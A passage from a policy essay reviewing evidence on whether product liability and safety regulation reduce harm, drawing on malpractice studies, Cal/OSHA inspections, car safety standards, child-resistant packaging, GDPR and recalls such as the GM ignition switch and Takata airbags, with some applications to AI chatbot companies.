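Later work has mostly measured innovation. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi (2012) describes his research with Michael Moore, which compared companies' liability costs with their spending on research and development. Moderate liability was associated with more product research, but very high liability was associated with less. Viscusi accepts that it is hard to tell which caused which. More research also doesn't necessarily make products safer, since a company might spend the money on a more addictive design instead of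 a safer one.

Viscusi also cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, which linked several liability reforms to about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, excluding car accidents, between 1981 and 2000. If that is right, less liability made people safer overall. One plausible reason is that caps on noneconomic damages sometimes increase the number of doctors in a state, as Courtemanche and Garuccio found. Another is that companies introduce more new safety products when they fear lawsuits less. Neither explanation would mean that manufacturers took more care with a given product. The study also assumes, as such studies usually do, that states with and without the reforms would otherwise have followed similar trends.

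Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo showed in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) that liability can also affect a manufacturer's suppliers. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued the much richer company that had supplied its raw material. Suppliers became wary of selling to implant makers, and patenting of new implants fell sharply compared with patenting of other medical devices. Many companion apps similarly run on another company's model. Lawsuits against model developers could lead them to check their customers more carefully, or to stop supplying risky apps, including some useful ones.

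Surveys show more directly what manufacturers do, though they rely on executives' own accounts. Schwartz describes two from the late 1980s by the Conference Board, a business research group. The first covered 232 large corporations. About 32% said product liability had led them to make a design safer, and 37% said it had led them to improve labelling. The second survey went to 2,000 chief executives, and about 270 replied. The table shows how their companies had responded to liability they had experienced and to liability they only anticipated.

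| Response, according to chief executives | After actual liability | In anticipation of liability |
|---|---|---|
| Improved warnings | 47% | 21% |
| Improved product safety | 35% | 19% |
| Redesigned products | 33% | 13% |
| Discontinued product lines | 36% | 11% |
| Decided against new products | 30% | 9% |

Warnings were the most common response in both columns, as one would expect if they are cheap and courts give companies some credit for them. But a third of companies that replied also said they had redesigned products. Companies were much more likely to report changes after actual liability than in anticipation of it, although strictly speaking only changes made in anticipation show deterrence. With so few replies, the percentages may not represent companies in general.

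Interviews can also be misleading. A 1983 Rand study of nine large manufacturers concluded that product liability had a powerful influence on design, but Schwartz read the details and found that liability had significantly improved safety design at only one of the nine.

### The chance of having to pay

Weak results could mean that people ignore liability, or that liability is too unlikely to be worth worrying about. Theodore Eisenberg and Christoph Engel tested the second possibility in a laboratory experiment, which van Rooij and Brownlee describe. Students played a public goods game. In the standard version, each player decides how much money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally. The group earns most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their money and taking a share of what the others put in.

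Eisenberg and Engel ran an experiment in which players who suffered from others' behaviour could sometimes claim damages. They varied the size of the damages and the probability that a claim was possible. When damages equalled the harm, as they usually do in real lawsuits, cooperation still deteriorated badly over time. Liability helped only when the probability of a claim was high enough or the damages were three times the normal amount.

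A game among students cannot show how a company with a legal department would behave. But the result agrees with research on crime, which finds that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. Some studies suggest that punishment starts to deter only when its probability reaches 25% to 40%, depending on the crime.

Expected payments from malpractice suits fall far short of the harm. Van Rooij and Brownlee report that only 2% to 3% of patients injured by negligence file a claim, and only half of those receive any money, so roughly 1% to 1.5% of negligent injuries lead to a payment. For the expected payment to match the harm, the average award would have to be about 70 to 100 times the harm. Even treble damages would leave the expected payment below 5% of the harm. In the earlier example of a company choosing between a banner and a real fix, strict liability made the fix cheaper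 than doing nothing only when victims recovered more than half of their losses.

The real gap may be a little smaller, because severely injured patients are probably more likely to sue. But the link between carelessness and payment is also unreliable, since the outcome does not match the merits of the case in about a quarter of malpractice claims.

Insurance weakens deterrence further. Engstrom notes that most doctors have malpractice insurance and that their own claims record usually does not affect their premium, so a careless doctor seldom pays more than a careful one. Even average premiums respond only partly to insurers' costs. Black, Traczynski and Udalova (2022) estimated in *How Do Insurers Price Medical Malpractice Insurance?* that a 10% rise in insurers' payouts and legal expenses eventually raises premiums by about 4%.

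Doctors are also unsure what the law requires. Schwartz cites a study showing that only 26% of surgeons had heard of a major Canadian ruling on informed consent two years after the decision. Nearly 60% of those who had heard of it said they had changed their practice.

### Gary Schwartz's middle position

Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, defended a moderate form of the deterrence argument, in which liability prevents a significant amount of harm but much less than economists' models predict. He argued that both the economists and their critics had asked the wrong question. The economists held what he called the strong form of the argument, writing as if a small adjustment to a liability rule would produce a matching adjustment in care. Their critics concluded that tort law hardly deterred anyone because of insurance, ignorance and human error.

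Negligence remains common despite liability, which is evidence against the strong form of the deterrence claim. In a Harvard study of 31,000 hospital patients in New York, about 1% were injured by negligence. Schwartz supported the moderate form with statistics, surveys and interviews. The Harvard researchers estimated that malpractice liability had reduced the rate of negligent injuries in New York by about 30%, although they had to extrapolate from differences between regions of the state.

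Some of Schwartz's best examples involve an identifiable danger that an organisation could fix. Injuries from anaesthetics often led to malpractice claims, and in the mid-1980s doctors at Harvard-affiliated hospitals developed a strict monitoring system, largely because of the threat of liability. Accidents fell sharply, and the national association of anaesthetists soon issued its own guidelines. In 1993, a jury awarded $78m against Domino's Pizza over a collision involving one of its drivers. The company then dropped its thirty-minute delivery promise and acknowledged that the verdict had influenced the decision.

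Schwartz also interviewed risk managers, whose job is to prevent accidents and handle claims. They said they wanted to prevent injuries anyway, but that the threat of liability helped them persuade their superiors to pay for safety measures. At one supermarket chain, management often rejected safety proposals that promised only customer goodwill. It usually approved a proposal when the risk manager could show that it would have prevented a recent payout. Safety staff at an AI company could presumably use a lawsuit in the same way.

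Schwartz probably gives interviews and examples too much weight, since people remember lawsuits that were followed by changes and forget the others. Many of the better statistical studies also came later, and most of those on malpractice found no effect. Van Rooij and Brownlee more cautiously conclude that in most fields nobody yet knows whether tort deters. The moderate position still seems the most reasonable because it fits both the many null results and the increases in harm that some careful studies found. A claim that liability never deters would conflict with the evidence on hospital injuries and company directors.

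### How far the evidence applies to AI companies

Most of these studies concern individual doctors and drivers, who have insurance and rarely face a claim. A large AI company should be more responsive to liability. Schwartz noted that many large manufacturers, such as Ford, paid claims themselves instead of buying liability insurance, and that big institutions should be reasonably good at estimating what they might owe. One design decision at an AI company also affects millions of conversations, so the company can weigh the cost of a fix against all the claims it might prevent, while a single surgeon has too few claims to make that calculation.

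Lawsuits can also lower a company's share price before any verdict. Viscusi and Joni Hersch studied 29 product liability lawsuits and found that share prices fell both when newspapers reported a pending case and when the company lost. This could make lawsuits matter more to AI companies that have sold shares to the public or plan to. It also gives these companies a reason to reassure investors quickly, which they might do with a prominent but ineffective safeguard.

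The biggest mismatch may be that most studies examine what happens when a legislature reduces decades-old liability, whereas AI companies are facing serious liability for the first time. Hospitals that have already set up safety procedures have little reason to abolish them when damages are capped. There is some evidence that increases in liability have larger effects than reductions, at least on prices. The AMA, the main association of American doctors and an advocate of caps, describes research on Illinois and Georgia, where courts struck down caps. Premiums for surgeons and obstetricians rose by 20% to 23%, while introducing caps had typically lowered premiums by 6% to 13%.

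Older studies of new liability also found large effects on safety. In 1908 Congress made it easier for injured railroad workers to sue their employers. Schwartz cites an estimate that this law saved as many as 32,000 lives over 72 years. Railroads were large corporations that could change how a whole workforce operated, so they resemble AI companies more than doctors do. Schwartz also cites two studies of laws that make bars liable for serving drunk customers. Both found fewer road deaths where these laws existed, and one put the saving at 800 to 4,000 lives a year. These estimates are uncertain, especially the one for railroads, because much else about railway safety changed over those seven decades.

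The chance that a victim of a chatbot will sue is also uncertain. Calculating it would require a count of everyone chatbots have injured, including people who never realised a chatbot had contributed to their injury. Bereaved families who have the chat logs may well sue more often than malpractice victims, of whom 2% to 3% sue, and people with milder harms probably sue less often.

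## Statistical studies and experiments on whether safety regulation works

The effects of regulation can sometimes be tested more rigorously than those of liability, because an agency with too few inspectors may choose at random which companies to visit. Researchers can then compare the companies it visited with similar ones it did not, which is close to a proper experiment. Those who study liability usually have to wait for a legislature to change the law.

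### Random inspections in California

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace-safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 similar firms that were eligible but not chosen. Relative to the comparison group, injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% and their cost fell by 26%. Both estimates are imprecise. The paper seems to state its confidence intervals in logarithms, which convert to reductions of about 2% to 16% for injuries and 8% to 40% for costs.

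Random selection matters because inspectors usually go where something has just gone wrong. Injury rates tend to fall after a bad year anyway, so an ordinary before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute some of that fall to the inspection. Levine (2012), in testimony to a House subcommittee under the same title, added that inspectors often make firms keep better injury records, which can make a workplace look more dangerous after a visit. The researchers therefore counted workers' compensation claims, which inspections should not affect in this way. The improvement lasted for at least five years, the longest period they studied.

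They also checked whether the inspections led to job losses. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval for employment ran from a fall of 0.5% to a rise of 5.8%, so large job losses are unlikely. The interval for sales was wider, from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%, so the study could have missed a moderate fall in sales.

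A Department of Labor review of the study rated its causal evidence as moderate. The researchers did not have the full list from which Cal/OSHA drew its random sample, so they chose comparison firms by matching on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited. But injury trends at inspected and comparison firms were similar before the inspections, so the inspections likely caused at least part of the difference.

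Both groups had to obey the same safety rules, so the study measured the effect of an inspection, not of the rules themselves. It probably understates what regulation achieves, because firms that were never inspected may have complied in case an inspector came. However, the sample included only single-site firms with at least ten employees in one state. Earlier research on American inspections was mixed. Levine lists several studies that found fewer injuries and three older ones, including one by Viscusi in 1979, that found no effect. None of these studies was randomized.

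### Publicising other companies' violations

An agency can also influence companies it never visits. In 2009 the federal workplace-safety agency, OSHA, began issuing press releases about employers it had fined at least $40,000 ($45,000 in some regions). Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA was far more likely to publicise the larger fine. Johnson then looked at what happened to other employers nearby.

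After OSHA issued a press release about an employer's violations, workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. Within 50 kilometres, the reduction was about 30%, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). Injuries also fell. A typical OSHA inspection leads to 48% fewer violations at later inspections of the same site, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Employers close to the offender therefore seem to have improved more than they would have after an OSHA inspection.

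Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. That number depends on assumptions about how many workplaces a press release affects. Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) quotes Johnson as counting about 311 inspections of similar workplaces within 31 miles, so the total combines modest improvements at many sites. The total would be much smaller in an industry with few companies, such as the one that makes the leading chatbots.

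Employers improved only where unions were strong, probably because bad publicity helps workers only if they have some power to make demands. Chatbot users have no equivalent of a union. Parents' groups, schools, app stores and investors might put similar pressure on a company, but this study cannot show whether they would. Lawsuits also generate publicity, so Johnson's result is not purely an argument for regulation. Still, an official finding that a company broke a specific rule is probably more convincing to its competitors than an allegation in a complaint.

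### Car safety standards

Car safety is a well-known success of product regulation. In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, a report for the US road-safety agency NHTSA, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) estimate that vehicle safety technologies saved more than 860,000 lives between 1968 and 2019. They credit 64% of these (552,174) to federal standards and the rest to equipment that manufacturers installed voluntarily. The technologies cost about $1 trillion over the period, in 2019 dollars, and had estimated benefits of $17.3 trillion, including the value of longer and healthier lives.

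Kahane, in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, explains how NHTSA estimates the number of lives that safety technologies save, using an example of 1,000 drivers killed in head-on crashes in cars with 1960 technology. An energy-absorbing steering column reduces deaths in these crashes by 12.1%, so 879 of the drivers would still have died. Seat belts reduce the remaining deaths by 42%, to 510, and air bags reduce those by 25.3%, to 381. The agency runs this calculation backwards, so if it finds that 381 belted drivers died in such crashes in modern cars, it infers that another 619 would have died without the three technologies.

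The calculation assumes that people would have driven the same cars in the same way, and that nothing else would have replaced the missing technology. Kahane accepts that if deaths had kept climbing, the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, and some people might have driven less at dangerous hours.

Splitting the credit between regulators and manufacturers requires a further assumption. Simons and colleagues treat the share of new cars that had a technology just before NHTSA proposed a standard as voluntary in all later years, and credit any increase to the standard. If 30% of new cars had the equipment before the proposal and all of them had it two years later, the standard gets credit for the other 70%.

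This method overstates the standard's effect if the technology was already spreading. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, was in 16.8% of new light trucks in 2004 and 49.4% in 2007, several years before the law required it in all of them. Some of that growth may have come from manufacturers expecting the rule, but much of it might have happened anyway. The method can also understate the standard's effect, because it counts equipment as voluntary if a company installed it before the proposal, even if the company did so because it expected regulation.

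Seat belts account for more than half of the lives saved in Kahane's estimates. Federal standards first took effect in 1968, but fewer than 15% of people wore belts in 1983. The largest gains came when states required people to buckle up, and the estimated number of lives saved by all vehicle technologies rose from 4,835 in 1984 to more than 11,000 in 1988. By contrast, the improved steering column protected every driver from the day they bought the car, and had saved about 80,000 lives by 2012. Safeguards that users have to switch on, such as a chatbot's parental controls, are more like seat belts, and no state can easily check whether a family is using those controls.

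### Whether drivers cancel out the gain

People may respond to a safer product by taking more risks. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that this had happened with the first federal car standards, which required equipment such as seat belts, padded instrument panels and better brakes. Peltzman compared the actual death rate with an estimate of what it would have been without the rules, and concluded that accidents had become less deadly but more common, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out.

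Drivers would have to take much more risk to cancel the benefit of a seat belt. If a belt reduces the chance of dying in a certain kind of crash by 42%, deaths stay constant only if such crashes become 72% more common (1 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 1.72). For a device that reduces the risk by 10%, an increase of only 11% is enough. Offsetting behaviour is therefore more likely to cancel the benefit of a weak safeguard than of a strong one.

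Most later work found much less offsetting than Peltzman did. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

State seat-belt laws provided a better test, because states adopted them at different times. Cohen and Einav (*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, 2003) found that belt use reduced traffic deaths, with no significant sign that drivers became more reckless. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*) repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among people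 in vehicles. The effects were smaller and less certain for laws that let police fine a driver only after stopping them for something else, which again suggests that enforcement matters.

People with strong reasons to take risks can still offset much of the benefit of safety measures by taking less care. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* studied Formula One, where drivers win by going faster, and estimated that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" but says that critics dispute how much drivers respond to safety regulation, not whether they do.

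Cohen and Einav's estimate of the benefit of seat belts was also significantly smaller than the one NHTSA used. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) gives a reason to expect such gaps. Much safety research relies on police reports, which describe only crashes. Suppose a driver speeds because a seat belt makes them feel protected, and crashes as a result. The police report shows that the belt helped the driver survive, but not that it contributed to the crash. Maheshri and Winston call the flaws in this kind of research fatal. That seems too harsh as a verdict on car safety as a whole, since studies of state laws avoid the problem and still find fewer deaths. But the problem is a good reason to treat NHTSA's total as an upper estimate.

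For chatbots, the closest equivalent to reckless driving may be parents supervising less. A parent who sees that an app has a teen mode might stop asking about the app. The child is probably still safer if the teen mode works well, but could be worse off than with no teen mode if it is weak.

### Child-resistant packaging

The United States began requiring child-resistant caps on aspirin in 1972 and on oral prescription drugs in 1974. In *The Safety Effects of Child-Resistant Packaging for Oral Prescription Drugs*, Gregory Rodgers (1996) found that the prescription caps were associated with a fall of up to 45% in the rate of deaths from these drugs among children under five, or about 460 fewer deaths between 1974 and 1992. The estimate allows for long-term safety trends and changes in how many drugs people used.

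*The Lulling Effect* (Viscusi, 1984) found no sign that requiring child-resistant caps had sped up the decline in aspirin poisonings, which began before the rule. Poisonings from other painkillers rose. Viscusi suggested that the caps had lulled parents into leaving medicines within reach, and that some people left the bottles open because the caps were a nuisance. Viscusi (1985) found little evidence that the Consumer Product Safety Commission's early standards for other household products had reduced injuries.

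The two studies of packaging cover different drugs and different outcomes, so they do not directly contradict each other. Rodgers had more years of data and counted deaths, which matter most and are harder to misreport. Caps could also have reduced deaths more than poisonings, if children who struggled with the bottle swallowed fewer pills. The rule for prescription drugs probably saved many lives, though Rodgers worked for the commission that administered it.

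Officials test child-resistant packages on a panel of young children and a separate panel of adults. The children get five minutes to open the package. Those who haven't managed it are shown how, then get another five minutes. At least 80% of the children must fail, and the adults must be able to open and close the package. The test therefore includes users who are trying to defeat the safeguard, and it rejects safeguards that make the product useless to everyone else. A chatbot test could also use both kinds of tester.

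### European data-protection law

A company can change software overnight, unlike bottles or cars, and can change it back just as quickly. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is probably the best-studied broad rule for digital products. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data. It protects people in the EU wherever the company is based, so researchers can compare what happened to users in the EU and elsewhere.

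The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, reduced tracking, at least for a while. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites. A week after enforcement began, the sites were using 15% fewer outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics companies, when they served EU residents. By the end of 2018 the overall reduction had disappeared, although it persisted among advertising vendors, the category that regulators examined most closely. This fits the evidence on inspections and suggests that software fixes may not last if nobody checks them again.

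Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz (2023), in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, studied an intermediary that served online travel companies. The number of consumers it could observe fell by about 12.5% after a privacy law gave people a clearer way to opt out. But it could follow the remaining consumers for longer, which made them more valuable to advertisers. The law therefore protected people who opted out more than it protected everyone else.

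The GDPR also had side effects. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, 2022), a study of 4.1 million apps in Google's app store, estimated that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave and halved the number of new ones. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman (2021) found that venture investment in European technology companies fell relative to investment in American ones. Garrett Johnson's team also found that websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, which initially increased the market share of companies such as Google and Facebook.

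Some of the lost apps may have been able to survive only by misusing personal data, in which case their exit was a benefit of the regulation. The same would be true of a companion app that closed because it could not stop sexual conversations with children. But some useful apps surely disappeared too, and none of these studies measured how much harm the reduction in tracking prevented. They show that regulation can change software on a large scale, but a fall in injuries would be stronger evidence that safety regulation works.

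### What the successful rules had in common

Regulation worked most clearly against harms that officials could count, such as deaths in cars or injuries at work, and that engineers already knew how to reduce or could study in a laboratory. Officials could test whether the product worked instead of relying on the company's description, and someone checked afterwards. GDPR had a vaguer goal, and its effect lasted best where regulators monitored companies closely.

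Chatbots meet these conditions for some hazards much better than for others. The table gives a rough judgment for three of them.

| Hazard | Can testers measure it? | Is there a known fix? |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining suicide methods to a teenager | Yes, with repeated test conversations | Mostly: refuse, stay in the conversation and refer to help |
| Sexual conversation with a child | Yes, with test accounts | Mostly, if the company can tell who is a child |
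| Growing emotional dependence | Only by following users for months | No agreed one |

A rule against explaining suicide methods could resemble a car standard, setting the test and the pass mark and leaving the engineering to the company. A rule against emotional dependence would have to rely on proxies, such as limits on session length or a ban on messages that beg the user to stay. Some of these might help, but the regulator would be guessing, unlike the designers of crash tests.

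Inspecting chatbots could be cheaper than inspecting workplaces, because an official can run thousands of test conversations without leaving the office. But a chatbot can give two different answers to the same question, and every new model needs fresh tests. A company could also train its chatbot to pass the official tests without making it safer in general, so the regulator would have to keep some questions secret and change them regularly.

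### Which rules get studied, and by whom

These successes may not be typical of regulation. Researchers need good data on harm before and after a rule, and they tend to have it for visible hazards with plausible fixes. Few would spend years studying an obscure labelling rule. The average safety rule is therefore probably less effective than the average rule in a well-known study.

Agencies also evaluate their own work. NHTSA's staff produced or published most of the estimates behind its total for lives saved. Kahane's model includes a technology only if the agency's own evaluations found a statistically significant reduction in deaths. This leaves out some small, real benefits, but also any technology that did harm. *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, NHTSA's press release for the 2024 report, credits all 860,000 lives to the agency's standards, over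 300,000 more than the report does.

Levine points out that members of OSHA's voluntary safety programme have far fewer injuries than their industry average, but that a low injury rate is a condition of joining. Members would therefore look safe even if the programme did nothing. Similarly, if AI companies with good safety records sign a voluntary code, those records would not prove that the code works.

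### How this compares with the evidence on liability

The evidence that regulation can reduce injuries is stronger than the evidence that liability can. No liability study covered so far comes as close to random assignment as the study of California inspections, which found that inspections reduced physical injuries at ordinary companies. Much of the best research on tort concerns doctors and drivers, and many of its results are null. Studies of regulation, especially older ones, also include null results, but fewer where officials enforced a specific standard.

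However, some of the credit given to regulation may belong to lawsuits. Kahn (1994), in *Regulation and Simple Arithmetic*, notes that modern product liability developed at about the same time as federal safety regulation, in the late 1960s and 1970s. A study that compares products before and after a rule can easily capture the effects of both. Kahn was mainly concerned with the costs of regulation, but says the same problem applies in principle to its benefits. Carmakers in the 1970s had to satisfy juries as well as NHTSA, and courts often demanded at least as much as the federal standards.

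Lawsuits may also explain why companies obey rules that agencies barely enforce. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* (Rose-Ackerman, 1994) cites a study of woodworking firms by David Weil (not the Gabriel Weil who writes about AI liability). Most of the firms complied with OSHA standards despite weak enforcement, and Weil speculated that they feared higher tort judgments and insurance costs if they were caught violating them.

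This problem barely affects the California study, because the inspected and uninspected firms faced the same liability law. But the study cannot show how well inspections would work if nobody could sue, or how well lawsuits would work without inspections. An experiment that varied both inspections and liability would answer the question directly, but none of the research described here varied both.

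## Recalls, lawsuits and regulators in the history of dangerous products

The histories of dangerous products that faced both lawsuits and regulators show which of the two found the defect and which got it fixed. Most end in a recall, a formal campaign to repair, replace or withdraw the product.

### How a recall begins and ends

Car recalls in the United States often begin with complaints from drivers. The road-safety agency NHTSA was receiving about 330 a day in 2015, and its screeners set aside roughly 90% of them, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015). Manufacturers must also send the agency quarterly data on deaths, injuries and warranty claims. If the staff see a pattern, they can propose a formal investigation.

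Once a manufacturer decides that its cars have a safety defect, it has five days to tell NHTSA. It must then write to owners within 60 days and offer a free repair. It must report the number of repairs every quarter for two years, then every year for three more. The reports end after that, even if many cars still have the defect.

Companies start most recalls without an order. In *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, Mashaw and Harfst compare these voluntary recalls to paying taxes, because a company that hides a known defect risks fines, lawsuits and a hearing in Congress. Most recalls of household products are also voluntary, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) negotiates them with the companies.

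Many dangerous items never get repaired. The table combines figures for cars from NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) with figures for household products from CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts* (2018).

| Recalled items | Share corrected |
|---|---|
| Cars from major manufacturers, after five quarters | 61% |
| Cars, if the repair was available within 60 days | about 80% |
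| Cars, if the repair took a year or more to become available | about 50% |
| Household products in consumers' hands | about 6% |
| Household products, if the company could contact nearly every buyer | about 50% |

*Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) also gives a more flattering CPSC figure, an overall correction rate of 65%, but this includes stock that never left the warehouse or the shop. Suppose a company recalls 100,000 heaters, of which 70,000 are unsold. If it retrieves all of those and 6% of the rest, it has corrected almost 72% of the heaters, but 28,200 dangerous ones are still in people's homes.

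The 6% figure is probably too pessimistic, because many people throw a cheap product away without telling anyone. In a CPSC study of 32 recalls, about 25% of the consumers thought to still be using the product contacted the company. But the agency counts a repair kit as a correction when a consumer asks for it, whether or not they install it.

Software makers can avoid much of this problem by sending a fix to every user at once, as Tesla has done in recalls of its driver-assistance software. They still have to find the defect and design a fix that works.

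### The General Motors ignition switch

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small General Motors (GM) cars turned too easily. If a driver's knee knocked the keys, the engine could cut out, and the airbags would then not inflate in a crash. By June 2015, GM's compensation fund had approved 114 claims for deaths.

NHTSA had received complaints about the problem since 2003. In 2007, GM gave the agency a state trooper's report that named the switch as a possible reason the airbags had failed in a fatal crash. Two staff members reviewed the report, and neither noted the link. That November, a panel decided not to investigate the airbags and kept no record of its reasons. The employee who was supposed to keep monitoring the problem left in 2008, and nobody took over.

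GM's engineers knew in 2004 and 2005 that the cars were stalling. According to Valukas (2014), in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, they didn't realise the airbags would fail too, so they treated the stalling as an inconvenience and debated whether a fix was worth the money. One dealer took a key off a customer's key ring and told him to watch his knee while driving.

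In 2006, the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stronger one but kept the old part number. The change made new cars safer but did not fix those already sold. Because the part number was the same, GM's investigators could not work out for years why cars with supposedly identical switches had such different accident records.

A lawsuit exposed the change. The parents of Brooke Melton, who died in a crash in 2010, sued GM, and in 2013 their lawyer's expert found that switches from different years did not match. GM's outside lawyers called this a "bombshell", according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). GM still took another ten months to begin the recall, which eventually covered about 2.6 million cars.

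The Melton case is good evidence that lawyers can use discovery to find what a regulator has missed, but much weaker evidence that lawsuits deter companies. GM's outside lawyers had warned by 2011 that juries might award punitive damages, yet the internal investigation dragged on for two more years. The recall also reached only some of the cars. Across all of GM's 2014 recalls, owners had brought in 55.7% of the vehicles after five quarters.

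### Firestone tyres and secret settlements

In the 1990s, the treads of some Firestone tyres began to peel off at speed, often on Ford Explorers, which could then roll over. NHTSA eventually linked 271 deaths to the tyres. Injured people had been suing for years by the time the agency opened an investigation in May 2000. An analyst at the insurer State Farm had sent the agency a list of 21 cases in 1998, but it did nothing until a Houston television station's report in February 2000 brought in a wave of new complaints. Firestone recalled 14.4 million tyres that August, of which about 6.5 million were still on the road.

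*The New York Times* reported in 2001 that a group of plaintiffs' lawyers and a consultant had spotted the pattern by 1996 but kept it from NHTSA. They feared that the agency would investigate, find no defect and so damage their clients' cases. Most of the deaths came later. The lawyers had a duty to their clients and not to other drivers, so their silence was a predictable result of relying on private lawsuits to discover hazards.

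Settlements can also keep evidence secret. A company will often pay more if the family agrees to keep quiet and return its documents, and a family that needs the money has little reason to refuse. The Meltons first settled with GM in 2013, months before the public heard about the switch. They sued again after the recall, and their lawyers said new documents proved a deliberate cover-up. Gardner Business Media's *Lawyers Say GM Covered Up Ignition-Switch Defect* reports that this case also settled, with the evidence under seal. Valukas, whom GM had hired, found incompetence but no deliberate concealment. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the documents.

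Companies may hand over documents more readily if they expect them to stay private, but this is a weak argument for confidentiality when a danger is continuing. Since 1990, Florida has restricted court orders and agreements that conceal a public hazard, which seems a sensible compromise.

Replacing the tyres removed the immediate danger. Within months, Congress also passed a law that created the quarterly reports described above, so that NHTSA would not have to depend on lawyers or television stations. NHTSA still missed the GM switch defect. In 2011, its analysis of the new data ranked the Cobalt second among 22 vehicles for injuries attributed to airbags and fourth for deaths, but the agency did not investigate. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that NHTSA relied on an "honor system" for the data. Some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" to avoid reporting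 a fire, and one left out about 1,700 claims of death and injury.

### Takata airbags

Takata, a Japanese supplier, filled its airbag inflators with a propellant that could degrade after years of heat and humidity. A degraded inflator could explode in a minor crash and spray metal at the driver. Honda received its first field report of a faulty Takata inflator in November 2001, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *NTSB to Release Long-Awaited Tire Safety Recommendations*, although that early case concerned bad welding. Honda began recalling driver's airbags in 2008 and had to widen the recall repeatedly. NHTSA opened an inquiry in 2009, closed it the next year, and did not force a national recall until 2015.

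The first evidence that Takata's airbags were dangerous came from the manufacturers' own reports of injuries. Lawsuits did little to speed up the recalls, partly because Honda and Takata settled early claims privately. In 2017, Takata pleaded guilty to fraud over false test data and then filed for bankruptcy. It could not pay what it owed, so carmakers had to pay for much of the repairs.

NHTSA was more useful once the recall was under way. Replacement parts were scarce, so the agency ranked cars by age and exposure to heat and made manufacturers repair the most dangerous first. A court hearing one family's case could hardly have organised that. Progress was still slow. Mercedes-Benz had repaired only 12.2% of its Takata cars after five quarters, compared with 70.2% of the cars in its other recalls. The Congressional Research Service (2020) reported that nearly 16 million airbags still needed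 replacing in July 2020. Some early replacements contained the same propellant, so those cars needed a second repair.

### Drop-side cribs

Drop-side cribs had a side that slid down so parents could lift the baby out. If the hardware broke or parents assembled the crib wrongly, the side could come loose and leave a gap in which a baby could suffocate. The CPSC linked at least 32 deaths to these cribs between 2000 and 2010.

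The agency first dealt with the problem one brand at a time. It knew of a baby's death in a Simplicity crib in 2005, but Simplicity recalled a million cribs only in September 2007, after the *Chicago Tribune* started asking questions. Recalls of other brands followed, including one of 2.1 million Stork Craft cribs in 2009. The usual remedy was a free kit that fixed the side in place. A kit protected a baby only if the parents heard about the recall, ordered the kit and fitted it correctly. Shops could still sell other brands with the same basic design.

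In 2008, Congress ordered the CPSC to write mandatory standards for infant products. The crib standard banned the traditional drop side and required stronger hardware and tougher tests. Since June 2011, nobody has been allowed to sell a new or second-hand crib that fails it. The standard meets the criteria for an effective fix much better than the kits did, because it covers every brand and requires no action from parents. However, it could not remove old cribs from people's homes, and it took effect six years after the death in the Simplicity crib.

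### Whether recalls reduce accidents

In *Do vehicle recalls reduce the number of accidents?*, Bae and Benítez-Silva (2011) combined accident records with recall data for each model of car. They estimated that a 10% increase in a model's recall rate reduced its accidents by 0.78% to 1.6%. The effect was larger for recalls classed as hazardous and for accidents that injured someone. Models whose owners got repairs more reliably also had fewer accidents in later years, although this may be because such owners drive more carefully.

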